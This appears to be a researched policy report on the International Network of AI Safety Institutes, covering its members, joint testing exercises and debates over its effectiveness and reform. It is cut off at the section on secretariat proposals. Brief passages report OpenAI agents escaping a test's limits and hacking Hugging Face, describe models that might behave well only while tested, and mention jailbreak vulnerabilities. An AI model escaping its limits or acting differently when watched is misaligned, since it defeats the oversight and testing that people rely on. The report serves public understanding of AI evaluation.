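# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes: how effective it has been and what could replace or strengthen it

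## What the network is and how it works

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of ten government bodies, nine national and one from the European Union, that study and test advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The members compare their methods of testing AI models, sometimes test the same model together, and publish advice on testing. The network itself has no power over the companies that build the models.

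### AI safety institutes and evaluations

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, whatever its official title. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares these three. All were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, and none could regulate. They did research, helped to develop standards, and worked with other governments and with industry. Evaluations were part of all this work.

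An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, give expert knowledge of chemistry or biology to someone who meant harm, or carry out sequences of actions that people would struggle to control. They also tested whether users could get round the model's refusals, which is known as jailbreaking.

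Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help a beginner break into a computer network. The evaluators first write down the claim they want to test. They then choose or build a set of relevant tasks, run the model on them, score the output and report the result with an estimate of its uncertainty. They also make many small choices, such as how many attempts the model gets, which software tools it may use and how much effort to put into wording the instructions. Evaluators call drawing out a model's best performance elicitation. It matters because a model that fails a task under careless instructions may pass it under good ones. In *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), an article by the UK institute (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) on the network's discussions, the members distinguish tests of best-case performance from tests of performance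 in ordinary use. They also advise evaluators to read the transcripts of the runs, because a score can be wrong for reasons that can't be seen from the number alone.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its public release. It mostly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and depends on access from developers, the companies that train them. The US government's testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can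 measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Developers grant access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

Governments had good reason to compare their tests. If one institute allows a model ten attempts at each task and another allows one, their scores for the same model will differ, and a minister reading both reports will not know whether the model or the method caused the difference. US, UK and Singaporean experts ran into this problem in a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B before the network's launch. Small differences in method could affect the results, according to NIST's fact sheet for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024). Language adds to the difficulty because a safeguard that works in English may work differently in other languages.

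The US hosts also wanted to spare members from duplicating one another's work and to avoid a "patchwork of global governance" that could hamper innovation. Institutes with fewer specialists had the most to gain from sharing work. Araujo and colleagues expected Japan's institute to adopt evaluations that other institutes had developed, and thought the EU and Canada might also rely on the UK and the US. A network can save developers from dealing with each government separately, but Araujo and colleagues also warned that a leak becomes more likely with each additional institute that holds confidential details of a model.

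### The founding and the mission statement

The network began at the second AI summit, in Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* on 21 May 2024. Six months later the US Departments of Commerce and State convened the founding meeting in San Francisco, where, TIME reported, institutes from nine nations and the European Commission met experts from industry, universities and civil society. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, which was the first chair. Kenya became a founding member without having endorsed the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had endorsed it but were not founding members.

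The membership has stayed the same since, and neither China nor India belongs. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members in July. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It refers to the network by its current title, as a means of making evaluations more comparable across regions, but doesn't list its members or announce new ones.

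The founding text is a short mission statement, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued on 21 November 2024. In it the members describe the network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and name four areas of joint work:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the scientific community, and sharing the most relevant results.
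- **Testing:** building common best practices, which "may include" joint testing exercises and the sharing of results from members' own evaluations.
- **Guidance:** finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** sharing information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The wording commits members to very little, and an institute that declined to share any results would not breach it. Each of the four items begins with "We plan" and is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members also undertake all of it "in line with our mandates", so national instructions come first.

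The statement sets no budget, creates no secretariat (permanent staff to run the network between meetings), and has no rules for making decisions or admitting countries. It does not specify which models the institutes should test or what should happen if a test finds something alarming, and it does not mention AI developers by name. NIST said the members would use their San Francisco meeting to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, so some of these gaps may have looked temporary at the time.

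### Members of different kinds

The network's "institutes" have rather little in common because governments chose broad wording in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) supports networks among safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions, "including supervisory bodies", so a government could join with whatever body it had.

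The UK institute is a research body with no regulatory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government built it from scratch to work like a start-up, and it recruited well-known AI researchers. It designs and runs its own evaluations and has released its testing software, Inspect, for others to use.

The US member is a centre within NIST, the US standards agency, and has been renamed twice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's current name, sets out its duties. The centre is the government's main contact for AI companies, makes voluntary agreements with them, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems and represents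 US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Japan's institute is closer to a coordinating office. It sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry. It gathers information from industry and universities, examines evaluation methods and helps write standards. Araujo and colleagues note that it had explicitly ruled out doing its own research and development. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) nonetheless classed its role as research and development because of its work on how to design evaluations, which suggests that these categories are loose.

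The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. In the 2024 comparisons, it was the only body in the group with such powers. The think tank Centre for Future Generations argued that it was not really an AI safety institute. The European Commission had given it that role retroactively, and more than 104 days after its launch it still had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The think tank took these vacancies as a sign that the office's structure, which the Commission had designed around the AI Act, might make it hard to do an institute's work, though the office was only a few months old at the time. It also worried that developers might be less willing to trust the office as a tester because it enforces the law on them.

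Other members don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). France started with an evaluation centre that drew on its national computer science institute and its metrology laboratory.

These differences affect how each member uses a shared test result. The UK institute uses a worrying result to inform ministers, while the US centre gives it to the company as a reason to improve the product voluntarily. The EU office could use it as evidence in a legal proceeding. The US centre's duty to resist foreign regulation is also in tension with the EU office's duty to regulate, since many of the companies involved are American. The Carnegie Endowment expected the network's success to depend on whether such different bodies could make their frameworks work together.

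The UK and US governments also describe the network's purpose differently. In the press release announcing the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the UK's AI minister spoke of public trust in the technology. Two months later, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described US participation as aimed at practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". So far, the network's technical focus has let the two governments agree on how to score tests without agreeing on why they are scoring them.

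### Meetings, coordination and decisions

The network meets at most a few times a year, usually alongside a larger event. In December 2025 the US centre hosted the members in San Diego during NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. They planned their next meeting for the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and in July they met in Seoul alongside another research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning. Meeting at these events saves travel and puts government testers in touch with researchers and companies, who take part in some of the sessions.

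At its launch the network worked on three topics, which were the risks of synthetic content such as faked images, the testing of foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications), and risk assessment for advanced systems. Since the change of name, its public work has centred on how to measure and evaluate AI. The members have not announced formal work tracks to replace the original three. Instead, they divide questions among themselves. After San Diego they published lists of the points they agreed on and the points that remained open, and individual institutes then wrote about some of the open ones. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about how to set priorities when time and money are short. The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026,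 and the members plan to work next on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

The UK has organised this work as Network Coordinator since December 2025. The UK government's announcement described the role as "helping shape" the members' efforts, which falls short of executive authority. In February 2026, UK AISI said it would lead the drafting of more detailed guidance. It referred to its role as Coordinator "in 2026", which leaves open who will hold the role in 2027.

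Nothing in the mission statement or the UK's later accounts of the network provides for a common budget or for legal personality, which would let the network hold money, employ staff and sign contracts. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, but each donor funded its own programme, and none of the pledges went into a fund controlled by the network. Korea committed $1.8 million a year through its institute, Australia paid through its national science agency, and the Knight Foundation offered $3 million for scholarship on the subject.

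The network makes decisions by consensus, so members publish what all of them can accept and set the rest aside. They set aside standard templates for evaluation reports, for example, because participants in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a template should be. They could not settle the matter by a vote, and no member has to follow the guidance the network publishes. This arrangement requires little of members and is unlikely to offend them, but it also lets any one government keep a subject out of the network's publications.

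### Four views of the network

People who accept this description still draw very different conclusions from it. Some think a small technical forum is enough, because governments most need comparable tests from one another and a light structure suits that work. Sceptics reply that such a forum cannot make AI safer, since measuring a danger better does not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. A third group would keep the network but give it a secretariat and a charter that sets out membership, decision rules and duties. The most ambitious proposal is a testing body that would get its powers and funding from a treaty.

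This dispute is partly about what governments ought to want, which evidence will not settle. Much of the rest is about facts, such as whether the network's output has changed how anyone tests or releases a model, whether the institutes have the money and staff to keep up with developers, and whether developers will keep giving them access to models without a legal duty to do so. The case for a firmer structure depends too on how well the present one withstands a change of government in a leading member, and on how much of its work the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 and the United Nations already do. A treaty would also need enough governments willing to sign it, including those whose companies build the most capable models.

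## The case for keeping the network small and technical

One reason to keep the network small and technical is that test results from different countries can be compared only if the methods match, and matching them takes specialists more than diplomats. Specialists who meet informally can agree quickly and revise their advice as models change. Their forum also has no power over anyone, so a government that dislikes international oversight has little reason to leave. The institutes mostly describe what their own work needs and rarely argue outright against a larger body. Outside analysts have made the broader argument for spreading expertise across many countries.

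### One model, several scores

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) shows how much scores can differ when institutes test the same model in different ways. In late 2024, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. One of the tests, SQuAD2.0, includes reading questions that the passage doesn't answer, to catch models that make answers up. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK test, which used basic instructions, and 77.5 in Singapore's, which added four worked examples. It scored 82.7 in the US test, where the team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions.

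The UK and US teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so chance does not explain the gap of more than nine points between their scores. Each margin covers only the uncertainty within that team's method. Neither score is wrong, but the UK figure is closer to performance in ordinary use and the US figure is closer to best-case performance. For a dangerous capability, the US figure matters more, because a determined attacker will also refine the instructions.

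Some gaps in results come from plain mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first got 89.9% and the US 96.4%, although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. When the teams shared their code and read the transcripts together, they found that their software extracted answers differently and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

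Attempt limits can produce bigger gaps than either of these. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An institute that allows one attempt could therefore report 20%, and one that allows ten could report 89%, for the same model on the same task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of inconsistency in the network's third joint exercise, in which two models repeatedly attempted a set of cybersecurity challenges called Intercode. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other did so for 49%.

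The same exercise offers some evidence against the comparability argument. Most of the settings the institutes varied had little effect on success rates, and none mattered as much as the choice of test. The only significant effect was that one model did worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, attributes this effect to the other model, and the discrepancy is a small reason for institutes to check one another's results. The exercise covered only two models and had limited statistical power, so it can't show that settings rarely matter.

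An AI agent runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and takes it through a task. Later research suggests that how consistently models rank in the same order under different scaffolds depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this consistency on a scale where 1 is full agreement. It ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, with wide uncertainty around the lower figure.

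*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that estimates of how often models gave unsafe answers varied more when the scorer changed (a median standard deviation of 0.155) than when the set of prompts changed (0.099). This supports a distinction in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which asks evaluators always to score in the same way but lets prompts differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance. Evaluators can therefore match their methods without making every test identical, but someone has to judge which differences are harmless.

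### Why specialists, and why informally

Engineers from the three institutes met every week and traced the gap on GSM8K to their own code, a problem diplomats could not have solved by negotiation. Testing in several languages raises similar technical problems. When the US team tested Llama in fourteen languages, it supplied the examples of reasoning in English, and members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. In the third exercise, members translated tasks into eight languages and had to decide how much of each software tool, including its name, to translate as well. Countries without a frontier laboratory can contribute to this work, as Kenya's institute did by writing ten new fraud tasks.

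Another reason to keep the membership small is that ten institutes that know one another can securely share sensitive information, such as jailbreaking methods, more easily than a hundred can. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), Canada's institute proposes that evaluators withhold these methods from the public but send them securely to trusted bodies, including the network's members.

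The evidence on speed is mixed. At the founding meeting, members agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, as recorded in MLex's *International AI safety network agrees 'aspects' for advanced risk assessment, collaboration* (2024). They agreed quickly, but few governments would object to any of those words. The members then took about seven months to get from their San Diego discussions to finished guidance on automated tests, which is fast for ten governments. However, they built on advice that NIST had already drafted, and they left agents and tests of safeguards for later. So the members can agree quickly when one of them has done much of the drafting and the subject is fairly settled, but it is less clear that they could when their governments' interests conflict.

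The case for being able to revise advice is stronger. In the third exercise, doubling an agent's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and it did not. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest cyber task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, the estimate was around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million.

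No single larger token budget would work for every test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that raising typical published budgets brought large gains on hard mathematics and cyber tests but much smaller ones on a health test. A treaty that had fixed the token limit in 2025 would have needed changing by 2026, while an informal group can publish new advice. This is a good argument against writing test settings into a treaty, but a weaker one against having a treaty at all, because a treaty can leave technical rules to a body of experts. For example, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets its parties tighten existing controls without ratifying the agreement again.

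### Keeping reluctant governments in

The network has kept governments with opposed views of regulation in the same group. The EU AI Office enforces a law on AI developers, and it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The US government has moved away from regulation, but it hosted the network's San Diego meeting in December 2025 and was still a member in July 2026. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed in September 2026. Under it, company boards oversee the audits, and no government body receives the findings or can punish a breach.

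Supporters of a small forum can fairly point out that the US has stayed in the network, but this doesn't prove that it stayed because the network is weak. NIST said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", and a government with that aim might also stay in a stronger body, where it would have more to influence. Staying in also doesn't guarantee that the US takes part in the network's work. The US, home of many of the leading developers, is not among the nine participants that Seah and colleagues list for the third exercise.

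### Komaitis and the internet bodies

Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy researcher, made the fullest outside argument for a distributed system in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (October 2026). He was responding to a call from more than 30 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, for stronger controls on frontier AI, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. The signatories also proposed exploring a new international institution to set standards and help verify compliance. Komaitis called the testing measures essential and said the proposed institution needed more thought.

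He worries that governments lack the expertise to test frontier models, so they depend on the companies they want to regulate for the evidence to do it. He would rather build expertise in many countries and connect it than concentrate what exists in a single global institution. That way, evaluations in London and Nairobi would be comparable, and researchers in each place could catch problems with local languages or public services that outsiders would miss. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes a similar case for several centres working in parallel.

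Komaitis's model is the internet, which no single organisation governs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of its technical standards. Anyone can join the IETF's working groups, which discuss drafts on open mailing lists. The groups decide by "rough consensus", meaning that a chair judges whether serious objections have been dealt with, rather than counting votes. The IETF publishes the results as documents called RFCs, which nobody has to adopt. Five regional internet registries each hand out blocks of internet addresses to network operators in their region, so that two networks don't claim the same address. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the pool of addresses that the registries draw from, as well as the domain name system.

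He also draws on internet security. In 1988 a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. Networks, companies and countries then set up their own incident-response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to link them. The teams kept their independence and shared what they learned.

Komaitis proposes more than the network now provides: mandatory testing, accreditation for institutes that handle frontier models, secure channels for sensitive information and controlled access to the models. Someone would have to run all this. The internet bodies have staff and budgets, and the registries are legal entities that charge fees. He therefore makes a good case for spreading authority among several bodies, but his argument gives little support to a network that has no permanent staff and relies on the UK to coordinate it in place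 of a secretariat.

### Would anyone have to follow the methods?

The comparison with the IETF is weakest on why people follow its standards. An operator that ignored the internet's protocols was immediately unable to exchange traffic with networks that used them, so no authority had to enforce compliance. An institute that ignores the International Network's methods can still score a model and publish the result, and a developer that ignores them can still sell its model.

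Pressure from outside evaluators might have some of the same effect. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several frontier companies had called for outside testers to work inside their firms. The signatories want each company to take in several evaluation organisations and let them report where their conclusions differ. Such differences are hard to interpret if every evaluator uses its own method, so common methods would be valuable. But the evaluators could just as well agree on a private standard instead of the governments' one.

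European rules give developers a stronger, legal reason to care about evaluation methods. The network's *Best Practice* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. This pressure comes from a regulator, however, not from the informality that supporters of a small forum value.

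FIRST may be a better comparison than the IETF. Response teams share information because a flaw in one network can threaten the others. Likewise, if testers in Singapore find a way round the safeguards of a widely used AI model, people in France can probably use the same method. Institutes therefore have a reason to share findings, even if they have no reason to adopt identical tests. They would still need the developer to fix the flaw.

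Komaitis acknowledges that AI is also far more concentrated than the internet was. A few companies hold much of the computing power and expertise, and they control access to the most advanced models. In an earlier essay, *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* (2026), he described the faith in light, technical, bottom-up governance as a product of its time. Large technology companies also hold "inordinate power" in the internet's standards bodies, according to *Transnational Digital Public Infrastructure, Tech Governance, and Industrial Policy*. Companies could find it even easier to influence a forum of AI testers that relies on them for access to models.

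### Agreement on method and decisions about release

The main objection is that agreeing on how to test a model does not determine whether it should be released. Ten institutes might all find that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks and still not know whether 60% is too high, or who could stop the company from releasing the model if it were. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

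Supporters of a small forum reply that these decisions belong to governments, which need sound measurements to make them. Canada's institute says in the ISED article that oversight and deployment decisions require good reporting. For example, a government might bar the release of any model that can complete two-hour cyber tasks 80% of the time. The model whose result rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours when UK AISI raised the token budget would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one. A company could choose the budget that let its model pass, and two countries with the same law could reach opposite decisions.

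This is a convincing reason to agree on methods before writing such a rule, or at least while writing it, but it doesn't show that agreeing on them is enough. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises evaluators to establish which decision their work will inform and what result would change that decision. By that test, the value of a small technical forum depends on some government having a decision to make and the power to enforce it.

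## The case that the network cannot make AI safer

A measurement makes AI safer only if someone acts on it, and sceptics doubt that anyone will. They make three arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that the members' results change nothing because nobody who receives them can stop a release. The second is that tests can uncover a danger but can't show that a model is safe. The third is that a body that decides by consensus can do only what its least willing member will accept.

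Most of the critics quoted here were writing about national institutes or about testing in general, but their points also apply to the network because it has no powers that its members lack. Arguments defending the network need the same caution, since a success by the UK institute isn't automatically a success for the network.

### Results without consequences

In the UK, this criticism comes from the institute's admirers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, called its work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. For example, the government has no statutory power to obtain models for testing and lacks powers to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public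 one.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body on data and AI, reached a similar view in July 2026. It found that the UK institute's testing was world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appears.

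Suppose testers find, three days before a launch, that a model gives usable help with a biological weapon, and that the only reliable fix would take four months. Neither the institute nor the minister it informs can delay the launch. The developer can, but delay costs money and lets competitors get ahead. If the developer launches anyway and the finding has no other effect, the test has made nobody safer.

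The weakest premise is that developers won't act unless forced. According to the think tank CEPA, the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), one of the institute's researchers described how companies usually respond: "They try to fix it, report something back to us."

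These cases refute the claim that a result without legal force changes nothing. They are weaker evidence about the four-month delay, because closing a loophole usually costs a company much less than postponing a product. They also come from the UK institute's direct dealings with developers, so the network can take credit only where a shared method or another member's finding helped testers catch something they would have missed.

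The EU AI Office is a regulator, so it could act on a fault that Singapore's testers found if it received the finding in a usable form. But *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that differences in legal mandates can hinder sharing. A developer that expects its test results to reach a regulator may also insist that the institute keep them confidential.

Evidence can also persuade a government to legislate, though this takes longer. On 29 November 2026 the UK institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this remained highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification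 and maximising the benefits of AI. He wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI in 2027, when the UK holds its presidency.

That is a short route from a testing body to a head of government, but so far it has produced only principles, not law. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Burnham also credited conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and cited a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the letter was one influence among several. The letter came from a national institute that predates the network.

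Incidents may influence politicians more than test results do. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in the House of Commons, then wrote a letter titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

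### What a test cannot show

Testing can prove that a model is able to give a dangerous answer, but not that it never will. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A million similar attempts could still produce up to about 3,000 dangerous answers. Even this limit holds only if the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who look for methods the testers missed.

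More attempts would narrow the statistical gap, but other gaps would remain. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) distinguishes existing models, which testers can examine directly, from future ones, whose capabilities they have to infer. It also distinguishes misuse by people from misalignment, in which an AI system acts autonomously in ways its developers did not intend. Misuse may be easier to evaluate, while the risks from misalignment "may prove intractable". For instance, a model that could recognise a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards.

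The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) makes a broader version of the argument. It is based on a literature review and on conversations with experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It concludes that evaluations are useful but can't by themselves establish the safety of products built on AI models, as ITPro reported in *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. For example, a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a company connects it to a payment system.

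Officials concede much of this. When the UK institute published its first report on trends in AI capabilities in December 2025, the UK government said the report was not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". In a letter to Burnham, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

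The argument shows that testing cannot certify a model as safe, but it doesn't show that testing is worthless. Crash tests don't prove that a car is safe either, yet they keep some dangerous designs off the road. OpenAI's fixes made GPT-5 safer than it would otherwise have been, although nobody could show that no other faults remained. However, if ministers treat a clean result as a certificate of safety, testing could even speed up the release of a model they would otherwise have questioned.

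Incomplete tests are also a problem for critics who want a regulator to decide on releases, because the regulator would have to rely on the same tests and would sometimes approve a dangerous model. A power to halt a release after an alarming result is therefore easier to defend than a rule that allows the release of any model that passes.

### The least willing member

Suppose the ten members want to agree how quickly an institute should warn the others about a dangerous capability. Eight would accept a deadline of a week, one would accept a month and one wants no deadline. If every member must agree, they will publish advice without a deadline. This could realistically happen, given how far apart the US centre and the EU office are on regulation.

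The argument holds only if members disagree about how much to demand. Many technical questions don't involve that kind of disagreement. For example, when the Singaporean and US teams found that their software was extracting answers differently, neither gave up anything by correcting it. Members are more likely to disagree about disclosure, access and the level of risk that should block a release, which are the questions on which the sceptics most want action.

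Members can also do more than the shared text requires, contrary to the argument's assumption. A government can set stricter rules at home, and a few institutes can run a test without the others, as three did with the cybersecurity tests in 2025. Consensus would do harm if developers began to cite the network's guidance as proof that they had done enough, or if governments used it as an excuse not to legislate.

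*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives a reason to think that vague agreements undermine cooperation. The article, which is about developers' safety policies, draws on experiments in which players had to contribute to a common effort to keep their group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold lay or how bad the consequences would be, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to contribute too little to make their own contribution worthwhile.

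Governments are in a similar position with AI, since nobody knows which level of capability is intolerable. The article on the OECD's site suggested that institutes could help define such thresholds. Defining them could make cooperation easier, but members of a consensus forum would find it much harder to agree on a threshold than on how to score a test.

Mengesha also offers a reply to the sceptics, arguing that where no strong institution exists, people should judge an arrangement by whether it improves coordination, not by whether it offers guarantees. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. A similar exchange might suit the network, because members could disclose different plans without having to agree on one. If coordination is the standard, a weak forum is better than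 none, unless it prevents willing governments from making a stronger agreement.

### What the critics would build instead

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants new UK law, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It acknowledges that most leading models come from companies in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, and calls for an international convention. So it sees national law and international cooperation as parts of one policy.

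Liability would give a company a reason to look for faults in its model, whether or not an institute tests it, because the company would expect to pay for the harm the model causes. At present, developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent the harm. Liability doesn't require anyone to prove a model safe in advance, which is an advantage over testing. But courts act after the damage, victims may struggle to show how an opaque system caused it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay.

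A third option is to have independent firms do the testing. Developers now test their own models or choose the firm that does it, and a company that picks its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a remedy in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published that September. Their clearinghouse would be a US federal body with four tasks:

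- **Oversight:** supervising the firms that audit AI systems.
- **Accreditation:** setting minimum standards and approving the firms that meet them.
- **Funding:** collecting an opt-in fee from the industry to pay for a market of auditors that new firms can enter.
- **Assignment:** matching auditors to audits, so that developers don't choose who examines them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial auditing, in which accredited outsiders check companies' accounts under a board that the government oversees. They prefer private auditors to a testing agency partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

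The clearinghouse would make a bad result harder to dismiss, but none of its four tasks includes stopping a release. Congress would still have to decide what should happen after a failed audit. Because the fee is opt-in, the developers who most need an audit could stay out. Auditors would also face the same limits as government testers in showing that a model is safe.

Independent testing has wide support. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the advocacy group Fathom, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a bipartisan federal draft among the supporters of independent testing, which Fathom itself promotes. The details deserve close attention because the companies being tested are among those supporters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".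 Independence is also hard to secure. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's own use of AI. Araujo and colleagues reported concerns that government institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

None of these alternatives makes the network redundant. Its guidance could help a clearinghouse set standards for accrediting auditors, a regulator develop tests it can defend, and a court decide what counts as careful testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a similar division of labour for the UK, in which the institute would help set requirements for testing firms and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. The sceptics have a strong case that the network can't make AI safer by itself, but the case that it can't contribute is much weaker.

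### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The clearest evidence against the argument from lack of consequences would be a developer postponing or withdrawing a profitable model because of an institute's finding, without a legal order. The network would deserve credit only if the finding depended on something its members shared, such as a test that one institute built and another ran. A regulator acting on another member's result or a law adopting the network's methods would also count as evidence, but a tally of meetings and guidance documents would not. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if a developer released a model despite a documented warning and every member that saw the warning did nothing.

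A track record could show that tests predict harm, though not that they prove safety. To build one, institutes could publish their expectations before each release and compare them with later incidents. The comparison would be imperfect, because a fault that a developer fixes in time causes no incident, and catastrophes are too rare to provide many cases.

To answer the consensus argument, the network would need to adopt a rule that a powerful member had first resisted and that burdened that member's own companies. For example, if the US resisted and then accepted a fixed deadline for sharing dangerous findings about American models, that would suggest that membership can change a government's position.

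## Proposals for a secretariat and a charter

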